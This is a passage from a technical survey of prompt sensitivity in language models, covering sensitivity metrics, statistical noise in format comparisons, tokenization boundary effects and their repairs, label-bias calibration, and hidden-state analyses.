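| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Gemma-2's judged accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly varied between templates, but its answers to seven of the 50 sampled questions changed between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA, answers to 24 of 50 questions changed. The MATH templates also differed in their solved examples, which may explain some of the changes on MATH.

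Requiring all 12 verdicts to match is a strict test, and it gets stricter with every template that researchers add. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, propose a measure that avoids this, called the PromptSensiScore. It is the average difference between the results of two prompts for the same item:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\sum_{a<b} |Y_{ia} - Y_{ib}|}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

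Here $N$ is the number of items, $n$ is the number of prompts, and $Y_{ia}$ is 1 if the model gets item $i$ right under prompt $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs. If the model fails an item under only one prompt, its result there differs from its results under the other 11, so the item's score is $11/66$, or 0.17. If it fails under three prompts, the score is $3 \times 9/66$, or 0.41.

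When each result is either right or wrong, an item's score equals the within-item variance $q_i(1-q_i)$ from Brittlebench times $2n/(n-1)$. This factor is about 2.2 for $n = 12$ prompts.

The human checks can be put on this scale too. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, for the agreement between templates. If $p$ is the model's accuracy, two randomly chosen templates disagree on this share of the items:

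$$(1 - \kappa) \times 2p(1-p).$$

For ARC-Challenge, $\kappa$ was 0.77, so at 90% accuracy two templates disagree on about 4% of items. For GPQA, $\kappa$ was 0.67, so they disagree on at most 16% of items at any accuracy, because $2p(1-p)$ can't exceed one half. Across all six benchmarks, the limit is about 9%. These figures support the artifact argument much more than the 52% and 73% do. A person who rewords a prompt once will usually get the same verdict, even if one of a dozen rewordings would have changed it.

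Zhuo and colleagues tested 12 prompts on HumanEval, where scores depend mainly on whether a program works, not on how the model phrases its answer. GPT-4o solved more problems than Llama 3 70B, averaging 79.8% against 70.8%, but it was also more sensitive to the prompt, with a PromptSensiScore of 0.15 against 0.07. On hard problems, Llama tended to fail under every prompt, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some prompts and failed under others. A model can therefore have low sensitivity because it fails consistently. Both models are from 2024.

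Better scoring also can't correct for an edit that changes the question. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each and labelled each answer individually. One original question asks for the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, while a rewording asks for the geographical location. Llama 3.1 gave the expected answer, Khartoum, only to the original. Because the rewording no longer asks for a city, this failure is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

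### POSIX

Two wrong answers count as the same result in accuracy and in the right-or-wrong version of the PromptSensiScore. POSIX, the index by Chatterjee and colleagues, ignores correctness and uses probabilities. For $N$ prompts with the same intent, let $y_j$ be the model's response to prompt $x_j$ and $L_j$ its length in tokens. The sensitivity $\psi$ is the average of

$$\frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

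over all ordered pairs of different prompts, and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over a dataset. The fraction measures how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Dividing by the length keeps long responses from dominating the result.

Suppose a model answers B to the silicon question in one format and C in another. The first format gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.25, and the second gives B 0.3 and C 0.5. Then

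$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.6}\right| + \left|\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.5}\right|\right) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Both answers are wrong, so accuracy doesn't change and the PromptSensiScore is zero. But $\psi$ would also be 0.69 if the model correctly answered D both times, with a probability of 0.8 in one format and 0.4 in the other. A researcher using POSIX alone couldn't distinguish this case, where a user would see the same answer both times, from the first, where the answer changes.

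Chatterjee and colleagues computed the index for eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 20 variants of each kind. On MMLU, new templates had by far the largest effect. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the index was 1.05 for templates, 0.13 for paraphrases and 0.09 for spelling errors. An index of 1.05 means that changing the template typically changed the probability of each token in a response by a factor of $e^{1.05}$, or about 2.9. The models generated five tokens per question, so part of this change may reflect how the model phrased its answer rather than which option it chose. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, paraphrasing usually mattered most. For the same Llama model, the index was 0.41 for paraphrases and 0.15 for templates.

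The calculation also takes a lot of compute. With 21 prompts per question, a researcher has to compute the probability of each response under the 20 other prompts, which adds 420 calculations for every question.

### How much spread chance produces

The spread uses only the best and worst formats, so it tends to pick out the luckiest and unluckiest results. Suppose ten formats all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each of them on its own random sample of 250 items. The standard error of each score is

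$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{250}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of ten normally distributed results exceeds the lowest by 3.08 standard deviations on average, so the researcher should expect a spread of almost 10 points even if all ten formats are equally good.

Using the same items for every format reduces this, because no format can get an easier sample than the others. Let $d$ be the share of the $n$ items on which two formats give different verdicts, and suppose that each switch is equally likely to help or hurt. The expected spread is then about

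$$c_k \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}},$$

where $c_k$ depends on the number of formats. It is 3.08 for ten formats and 5.02 for 100. The table gives some results, with $d$ at 20% wherever the formats share their items.

| Formats | Items | Expected spread from chance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250, a separate sample for each format | 9.7 |
| 10 | 250, shared | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1,000, shared | 3.1 |
| 100 | 250, shared | 10.0 |
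| 100 | 14,000, shared | 1.3 |

The last two rows resemble the results of Polo and colleagues, who tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, or roughly 250 per subject. Within a subject, the average spread was around 10 points for most models. Averaged over all subjects, the spreads were fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

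If two templates typically disagree on about a fifth of the questions, chance could account for most of the 10 points. The answers would still depend on the template, but no template would be better than the others for the subject as a whole. Alternatively, some templates may suit some subjects better, with these advantages cancelling out across the benchmark. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by splitting each subject's questions in half and checking whether the same templates score highest in both halves.

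At least one model, Gemma-7B-it, did better with some templates than others across many subjects. Polo and colleagues used Kendall's $W$ to measure how similar the template rankings were across the 57 subjects. It was 0.45 for Gemma-7B-it, while random rankings would give about 0.02.

The spread grows with the number of formats because $c_k$ does. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of their tasks. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, but chance also contributes to it. On the full ARC-Challenge test of 1,172 questions, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 points if 4% of the answers switched at random between right and wrong between any two templates. Gemma-2's standard deviation was 0.46 points when a judge scored its answers. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that any of the 12 templates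 was better than the others, though individual answers did change.

### Run-to-run variation

A model can also give different answers to exactly the same prompt. Even with greedy decoding, a commercial service may return different text, because rounding differences in the network's arithmetic can depend on which other requests the server is handling. The amount of change between identical runs is the noise floor, and only larger changes are evidence that the prompt matters.

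Suppose a model gets an item right 90% of the time with one prompt and 70% of the time with another. If a researcher runs each prompt once, the two results disagree with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34.$$

But two runs of the first prompt disagree 18% of the time, and two runs of the second disagree 42% of the time, for an average of 30%. Only 4 of the 34 percentage points come from the difference between the prompts. In general, if the chances of success are $q_a$ and $q_b$, the difference between the prompts adds $(q_a - q_b)^2$ to the average disagreement between runs of the same prompt.

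This complicates one of the results from Zhuo and colleagues. They tested five models on three wordings of each request in two sets of open-ended tasks, and a version of GPT-4 scored the responses from 0 to 1. For comparison, they measured the difference between the scores of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B on the same request. In AlpacaEval 2.0, rewording changed the scores by 0.01 to 0.04 on average, while the two Llama models differed by 0.17. In Arena-Hard, which has more difficult requests, rewording changed the scores by about 0.25, nearly as much as the 0.28 difference between the two Llama models.

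They conclude that models are still sensitive to wording on difficult requests. But if Arena-Hard scores vary by about 0.25 when the request stays the same, both Arena-Hard figures could be mostly noise. Running the original wording several times would show whether they are.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged ten pairs of responses 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict was the same under both prompts for eight of the ten pairs with GPT-4o-mini and seven with GPT-4.1-mini, but ten pairs are too few for a reliable percentage. Taking a majority over 20 runs removes much of the noise, although a majority of 11 to 9 could still reverse by chance. The second prompt also tended to make the verdicts less consistent, especially for pairs that were already close.

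Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout and report no repeated runs. Results from the open models, which they ran on their own computers, probably varied little between runs. For the commercial models, some of the changes between templates may have been run-to-run variation, which would make the true effect of the templates even smaller.

### Estimating scores for many prompts

Testing 100 templates on every item requires 100 times as many answers as an ordinary evaluation. Polo and colleagues' PromptEval method estimates all 100 scores from a small fraction of those answers.

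1. The program picks one of the templates with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items. It repeats this until the budget runs out, so that every template and every item gets roughly equal coverage.
2. It fits a model from educational testing, in which template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and item $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

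3. For each template, it adds up the correct answers it has seen and the predicted probabilities for the items it hasn't tested, then divides by the number of items.
4. It sorts the estimated scores to find the median and other percentiles.

A template with $\theta = 1$ has a 73% chance of success on an item with $\beta = 0$ and a 27% chance on one with $\beta = 2$. Suppose the program has tried a template on 20 of 1,000 items and 15 answers were correct, and the average predicted chance of success on the other 980 is 70%. The program's estimate of the template's accuracy is $(15 + 686)/1000$, or 70.1%, while the raw accuracy on the 20 tested items is 75%.

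More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as the number of line breaks, so that results for one template improve the estimates for similar ones. On MMLU and two other benchmarks, all versions generally estimated performance much better than averaging the answers seen for each template. The method could estimate percentiles for 100 MMLU templates using about as many answers as two ordinary evaluations. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, with more needed toward the extremes.

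Polo and colleagues suggest using the median to describe typical performance, the 95th percentile to estimate what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th percentile to estimate what an inexperienced user might get. These percentiles are more stable than the single best and worst scores.

PromptEval's basic model assumes that a better template raises the odds of success by the same factor on every item. If a template helps on some items and hurts on others, the two effects largely cancel out and the template looks average. PromptEval is therefore suited to estimating the distribution of scores across templates but not item-level sensitivity. It also leaves the choice of templates to the researcher, and a different set would give a different distribution.

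## Why small edits change the prediction: tokens and training text

A network gives the answer options different probabilities partly because of the tokens in the prompt and the text it learned from. A better scoring rule can prevent a change in how the model phrases its answer from affecting the score, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities differ.

### Tokens at the end of the prompt

Researchers understand the effect of a trailing space better than that of any other small edit. Tokenizers usually work by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. In Llama 3.1, the line "Answer: D" becomes the first sequence below, while a prompt with a trailing space leads to the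 second.

```
Ordinary text:           "Answer"  ":"  " D"
Prompt ends in a space:  "Answer"  ":"  " "  "D"
```

The tokenizer never produces the second sequence when it splits the whole line at once. In the training data, a space token on its own is therefore good evidence that the next character is not a letter. The next character may well be a digit, because Llama 3.1's tokenizer keeps digits separate from the space before them. The extra space therefore makes "D" unlikely. It also makes the usual token " D" unlikely, because that would put two spaces after the colon.

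Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt boundary problem in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. In their example, OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gives " world" a probability of 3% after "Hello". After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.05%, although a reader would now be much surer of the word.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines the problem with a ratio. Suppose two continuations of a prompt $x$ begin with the same characters $s$ and then go on with $a$ or $b$. Moving $s$ into the prompt should not change how probable one is relative to the other:

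$$\frac{P(sa \mid x)}{P(sb \mid x)} = \frac{P(a \mid xs)}{P(b \mid xs)}.$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, because dividing the top and bottom of the left side by $P(s \mid x)$ gives the right side. For the silicon question, $s$ is the space, and $a$ and $b$ are the letters D and B. The invented probabilities earlier break the rule, since D was twice as probable as B after the colon but only 1.5 times as probable after the colon and space. If the rule held, the model would rank the letters identically in both formats.

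Punctuation at the end of a prompt can cause the same problem as a space. In *The Art of Prompt Design*, Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023) gave StableLM, another small open model, a prompt that ended in "http:". The model added a space before the two slashes, which makes the link invalid. Its vocabulary has a single token for "://", so a separate colon token almost never came before slashes in training. When the prompt stopped before the colon, the model completed the link correctly. They also found that about 70% of the 10,000 most common tokens are the beginnings of longer ones. That figure overstates the practical risk, because people who type a whole word, such as " the", seldom want a longer one that starts the same way, such as " there".

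### How much the boundary matters

In multiple-choice tests, the loss in accuracy is usually small. *Mind the Gap* compared the colon and colon-space formats on MMLU with 15 open models, using probability ranking. All 15 did better when the space was part of the letter's token, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points. Ranking hides much of the problem because it uses only the order of the four letters' probabilities, and a separate space lowers all four. The format still changed which model came first, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with colon-space to Qwen2.5 72B with colon.

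The largest difference was 11.7 points, for Qwen2.5 72B. The paper's text attributes it to HellaSwag, but the full results list it under TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 63.3% with the trailing space and 75.0% without.

The results go against a reasonable argument for the trailing space, which is that the list of options contains "D" without a space in front, so after "Answer: " the model can repeat a token already in the prompt. Five solved examples with the same spacing didn't close the gap, which was still 1.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. When the model reasoned before answering, the difference was half a point and not statistically significant.

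The damage is far greater when a model must generate the next few characters itself. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for realistic prompts that end in the middle of a token. These are rare in English but common in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, and in code, where several punctuation marks often form one token. Between 14% and 25% of word boundaries in their Chinese text fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer.

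Xu and colleagues gave each model a full sentence or program and the beginning of a copy, then asked it to continue the copy. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B did this correctly 94% of the time when the beginning stopped at a token boundary, but only 15% when it stopped at a word boundary inside a token. Across all models and languages, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points. Larger models did no better, and often worse. They suggest that a larger model has learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text, so it assigns even less probability to a sequence the tokenizer would not produce.

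Chat users mostly avoid this problem because a special marker separates their message from the reply. A trailing space in the message therefore falls in the middle of the model's input, and the reply starts at a proper token boundary. The problem returns when a tester writes the beginning of the reply, as *Mind the Gap* did by placing "Answer:" in the model's turn.

### Repairing the boundary

Lundberg and Ribeiro describe a simple repair called token healing. The software removes the last token of the prompt and requires the next token to begin with the removed text. For the silicon question, it would remove the lone space and allow only tokens that start with a space. The model could then produce " D", as it would have if the prompt had ended at the colon.

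Removing one token isn't always enough. The German word "Eigelb" (egg yolk) normally splits into " E", "igel" and "b". If a prompt ends in " Ei" as a single token, token healing removes it and then allows only tokens that begin with " Ei". This rules out " E", the token the model would normally use. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) handles more cases by going back several tokens.

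Hayase and colleagues avoid having to guess how far to go back. Their ByteSampler works as follows.

1. It lists every sequence of tokens that the tokenizer could produce and that covers the prompt, allowing the last token to run past the prompt's end.
2. It computes the probability of each sequence.
3. It picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities and continues from there in the ordinary way.

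For a prompt ending in "Answer: ", the list includes sequences ending in " A", " B", " D" and " The", each with the probability it would have had after the colon. The list is short because only the last few characters can belong to more than one token.

To compare the repairs, they had OLMo2-1B predict the next character after an arbitrary cut in English text. The model was right 29% of the time without a repair, 72% with token healing, 76% when the software went back two tokens, and 82% with ByteSampler. In Xu and colleagues' copying task with Qwen3-32B, token healing reached 99% in Chinese, 94% in code and 83% in German, while ByteSampler reached 100% in all three.

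These results establish that the token boundary causes these errors. Moving the boundary while keeping the text the same produces the errors, and correcting for the boundary removes them. The results don't show that tokens explain other kinds of prompt sensitivity.

### Unusual tokens elsewhere in the prompt

An edit that splits words into different tokens would always be harmful if networks could process only the usual token sequences. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?* by changing the tokens of the whole prompt without changing any characters. For example, the network might receive the word " cat" as " ", "c" and "at". The researchers ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, and the table gives the average percentage of the original score that each model kept.

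| Model | Random splits | One character per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

The models can evidently process token sequences that did not appear in their training data. This is consistent with the boundary results because the unusual tokens were all in the input, and the models replied in ordinary tokens. A model can correctly process "D" after a lone space and still be very unlikely to generate it there.

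Given this test, odd token splits are a poor explanation for differences of tens of points between formats. Randomly splitting words throughout the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by less than 7%. Replacing one colon with a dash disturbs much less of the prompt, and the tokenizer could usually produce the new sequence anyway. The comparison is rough, though, because many of the models with such large differences were base models.

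The choice of tokens matters when a task depends on individual characters. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Base models, by contrast, answered requests split into single characters with replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated an oddly split word 91% of the time, about as often as the instruction-tuned version. Both versions did little better than guessing when Zheng and colleagues showed them a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word with unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled.

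They conclude that both versions recognise the words but treat them as misspelled. The base model continues the text in the same style, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently to any input. To check this, they trained a small base model on requests and replies. It handled unusual token splits if a template separated the request from the reply, even one as plain as "Question:" and "Answer:". Without a template, only 7% of the words in its output were common English words, compared with 79% in the ordinary training.

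### Familiar wording and probable answers

A second explanation is that prompts work better when they resemble the training text. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, first tried to count how often their prompts occurred in the training data of OPT, a family of open models. Only 9 of 108 prompts for one task appeared there word for word, so they used perplexity as a substitute:

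$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. Perplexity is low when the model gives each token a high probability. A value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

In one study, researchers wrote a few prompts for each task by hand, then used GPT-3 and machine translation to expand each set to about 100 or more. They tested each prompt, without solved examples, on 1,000 items. On AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic, the largest OPT model scored 40.9% with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

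The table gives the Spearman correlation between perplexity and accuracy. A negative number means that prompts with lower perplexity tended to do better.

| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | −0.81 | −0.44 |
| DBpedia (topics) | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Emotion | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.18 | −0.51 |
| GLUE CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.20 | −0.14 |
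| Offensive tweets | 0.23 | −0.03 |

The relation between a prompt's perplexity and the model's accuracy is strong for some tasks and missing or reversed for others. Developers can use perplexity to choose prompts without having the correct answers. Choosing prompts this way raised accuracy by about 2 points on average.

Gonen and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about causes. The better of the two AG News prompts is also clearer, since it tells the model to choose a label, and clear sentences may tend to have low perplexity. To separate familiarity from clarity, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed. The study also varied only the wording, so it doesn't show whether a familiar separator helps.

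*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024) compared prompts with a large public collection of web text and found that most of the successful paraphrases were no closer to their nearest match than the original prompts were. This casts doubt on the idea that paraphrases succeed by matching specific passages in the training text. It is weaker evidence against the broader idea that familiar wording helps, because a prompt can have a low perplexity without closely resembling any one passage.

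The probability of the answer also matters. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that because language models learn by predicting text, they should do better when the right answer is probable text and when the task is common in the training data, even if neither has anything to do with how the task works.

A shift cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet turns "oxide" into "bkvqr". Decoding follows a fixed rule, so a program that applied the rule would do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. The language models tested did better on likely ones. A system that was unsure of some letters and filled them in with ordinary English would produce this pattern.

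*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common the task was. At first it scored about the same on common and rare versions of each task, but a difference appeared when the tests got harder. For example, when all the words began with "i", it sorted them into alphabetical order better than into reverse order.

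The model also formed acronyms from first letters and from second letters almost perfectly, but used far more tokens for the second, rarer task. Longer reasoning may therefore hide some of the difficulty instead of removing it. This model dates from September 2024, so the results don't establish how much current reasoning models depend on the probability of their answers.

All these experiments vary the answer or the task but keep the prompt's layout the same. They are good evidence that probability affects accuracy, but only indirect evidence about formats. A format could lower accuracy in the same way if it made the correct answer less probable text.

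### Format as evidence about the document

The base models that copied imaginary misspellings suggest a more general explanation. A model trained to predict text does better if it can identify the kind of text. An exam paper, a forum thread and a badly scanned book continue in different ways, and their layout helps tell them apart.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed this idea to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from solved examples in the prompt. Real documents keep to one topic and style for many sentences, so a network that predicts them well has to infer what the sentences have in common. Given solved examples, it infers what the examples have in common, which amounts to finding the task. In a formula,

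$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $z$ is a possible reading of the prompt, such as "an exam with its answer key". Each reading gives its own prediction, and the model averages them according to how well each reading fits the prompt.

Suppose there are two readings. If the prompt is an exam with its answer key, the correct answer has a probability of 0.9. If it is a forum thread where people are guessing, the probability is 0.2. In one format, the exam reading has a weight of 0.8, so the correct answer has a probability of

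$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76.$$

In another format, the exam reading has a weight of only 0.3:

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41.$$

The chemistry question is the same, and so is the probability of a correct answer under each reading. Only the weights on the readings have changed, which is enough to move the correct answer from likely to less likely than not.

Several weak clues together can cause a shift this large. The odds in favour of the exam reading fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.43 to 1, a factor of roughly nine. Four independent features of the layout would be enough if each were a little under twice as typical of forum threads as of exams. The effect also depends on the exam reading's starting weight. If that weight were 0.99, the same clues would lower the probability of the correct answer only from 0.89 to 0.84. This could be one reason why an edit that is harmless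 in one prompt does a lot of damage in another, as Sclar and colleagues found with single changes to formats.

On this account, a feature that is irrelevant to the task can still help predict text. A separator gives no information about silicon, but it may be more common in some kinds of training document than in others, and a good predictor of text would use that difference. The sensitivity would then arise because the network is predicting text, as it was trained to do, when the user wants something else.

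The account is a model of the process, and the evidence for it is mixed. Xie and colleagues tested it on a small artificial dataset in which each document had a hidden common concept. Two types of network trained on this data learned tasks from examples. Like large models, they were also sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did better with no examples at all. The results show that the mechanism can produce such behaviour, but not that models trained on ordinary text work the same way. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several later versions of the account with different assumptions.

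Researchers can test whether a language model's in-context learning is exactly Bayesian. Suppose a model sees a series of coin flips whose order doesn't matter and gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads. Its forecast for the flip after that may depend on how the next one lands, but the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability of each result, should also be 60%. This is the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports earlier work that found language models violating it, which suggests that their in-context learning is not strictly Bayesian. A looser version of the Bayesian account could still be true, with layout shifting a model's predictions towards one kind of document or another without following Bayes' rule exactly.

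The looser version is harder to test. The formula holds for any probabilities that are consistent with each other, and no one can observe the readings directly, so a new reading can explain almost any change in a model's answer after the fact. A stronger test would first measure which kinds of document use a given separator in the training data, then predict which way that separator will move the answers. The garbled replies in *Broken Tokens?* come closest to such evidence, because the models seemed to process the prompt as misspelled text and replied in a matching style.

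### Preferences for particular labels

A prompt can also push a model towards one answer before the model has seen the question. Zhao and colleagues, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), described three such biases in GPT-3:

- **Majority label bias:** the model favours the label that is most common among the solved examples.
- **Recency bias:** it favours labels that appear near the end of the prompt.
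- **Common token bias:** it favours labels that are common words in its training data.

The first two fit the idea that a model treats examples as evidence about what comes next, and the third is a form of familiarity. All three can produce the kind of label bonus that may explain the 4.3% score on task280.

Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates this preference and removes it. The researcher keeps the instruction and the solved examples but replaces the question with something empty of content, such as "N/A". The probabilities that the model now gives to the labels, $p_{\text{cf}}$, show what it prefers when it has no question to answer. The corrected scores for a real question are

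$$q = \operatorname{softmax}(Wp + b), \qquad W = \operatorname{diag}(p_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0,$$

where $p$ contains the label probabilities for that question. The matrix $W$ divides each probability by its "N/A" counterpart. The softmax keeps the order of the results, so the answer is the label with the highest ratio $p_k / p_{\text{cf},k}$.

Suppose a model is prompted to classify film reviews. With "N/A" in place of a review, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to "positive" and 0.2 to "negative". With a real review, it assigns 0.7 and 0.3, so the uncorrected answer is "positive". Dividing each label's probability for the real review by its probability for "N/A" gives $0.7/0.8 \approx 0.88$ for "positive" and $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative". The correction changes the answer because the review lowered the probability of "positive" from its level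 with no review.

The division is exact if a label's log-probability is the sum of the support from the question, $s_k(x)$, and a fixed bonus, $b_k$, up to a constant shared by all labels. If "N/A" supports no label over another, $p_{\text{cf},k}$ is proportional to $e^{b_k}$, and dividing by it cancels the bonus. Calibration therefore also tests the explanation, because if a fixed preference is causing the errors, removing it should raise accuracy without further training.

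It did, often by a lot. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on AG News and on TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for. The numbers after ± are standard deviations across different sets of solved examples.

| Solved examples | AG News, before | AG News, after | TREC, before | TREC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 | 47.4 | 57.4 |
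| 1 | 62.1 ± 6.3 | 77.1 ± 3.8 | 57.7 ± 6.0 | 75.7 ± 1.4 |
| 4 | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| 8 | 79.1 ± 2.6 | 84.3 ± 2.5 | 45.6 ± 4.0 | 66.9 ± 6.5 |

Calibration adds no information about the articles, so the model's probabilities must already have contained much of the information needed to classify them. This is strong evidence that label preferences caused many of the errors, although it doesn't show where the preferences came from.

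The evidence that calibration reduces sensitivity is less consistent. For the largest model, the standard deviation fell in five of the six comparisons with solved examples. For a version with 2.7 billion parameters, average accuracy rose in all six, but the standard deviation grew in five. Zhao and colleagues varied the examples in these comparisons but kept the format fixed, so the table doesn't measure how much calibration helps when the separators change. And "N/A" may not be neutral, since a model could associate it with a missing or negative answer.

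A fixed bonus also pushes every answer in the same direction. This can explain why a model chooses "positive" too often in one format and "negative" too often in another, but not why some switches remained in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* after the correction for letter preference. For those switches to occur, the prompt's form must change how the network processes the individual question.

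## What format changes do inside the network

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector, partly by copying information from earlier tokens through attention. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. The network computes the logits for the next token from the last token's hidden state at the last layer. If a separator changes how the network processes a question, the change must appear in these vectors.

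Researchers can record a model's hidden states and compare them between formats, but this shows only that the states and the answers change together. To test whether the states affect the answer, researchers can replace some of them partway through a run and see whether the answer changes. Both methods need the model's weights, so the results cover open models.

### Reading the format from a hidden state

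Sclar and colleagues recorded hidden states in LLaMA-2-7B. For each of 31 tasks, they ran 1,000 items in each of ten random formats and saved the last token's state at the last layer, just before the model would write its answer. They compressed these states, each a list of 4,096 numbers, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They then trained a classifier to predict the format from the compressed state, using 800 items per format for training and the rest for testing.

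With the top 100 components, the classifier named the right format at least 98% of the time on every task. Guessing would get 10%.

The classifier may only need to recognise the last token, because the saved state belongs to that token and formats often end differently. One format might end in a colon and another in a dash. Testing formats that share an ending but differ earlier would show whether the state also records the rest of the layout.

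A hidden state can also contain information about the format without the format affecting the answer. Suppose a state had only two numbers, the choice between options depended on the first, and the format changed only the second. A classifier could identify the format every time, yet the spread would be zero. Real states don't separate this cleanly, since the output layer uses all 4,096 numbers to compute the logits. But much of the format's effect could be on the logits of tokens that aren't answer options, such as a space or a line break.

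Sclar and colleagues therefore checked whether tasks with more distinguishable formats had larger spreads. They used a classifier with only the top two components, which does well when the format is one of the main sources of variation in the states. Its accuracy correlated with the spread at 0.42 for prompts with one solved example and 0.56 for prompts with five. Squaring these correlations shows that accuracy accounts for 18% and 31% of the variation in spread. The paper describes the two as "highly correlated" in its discussion, but the description in its results section, "moderately" correlated, is more accurate.

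The reported p-value for the 0.42 correlation is 0.000008, but the same correlation across 31 independent tasks would give about 0.02. The calculation probably includes several measurements from each task, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A third factor could also cause both the separability and the spread. For instance, if a task's items are short and similar, the format makes up more of the difference between prompts, and the model may also have less to base its answer on.

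### A bound on the change in probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain sensitivity by how far apart the hidden states of equivalent prompts are. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the states at some layer for two versions of a prompt, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. Let $\log \pi(y \mid h)$ be the log probability of the next token $y$, which is usually the correct option. The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ lists how quickly this log probability changes as each number in the state changes. For a small $\Delta h$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

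$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. It follows that

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|.$$

The bound on the right-hand side depends on how strongly the output responds to the state and how far the edit moves the state.

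For example, suppose the gradient is $(0.3, 0.4)$, which has length 0.5. If the edit moves the state by $(3, 4)$, a distance of 5, the log probability changes by $0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5$, which equals the bound. If the edit moves it by $(4, -3)$, the distance and the bound are the same, but the change is $1.2 - 1.2 = 0$.

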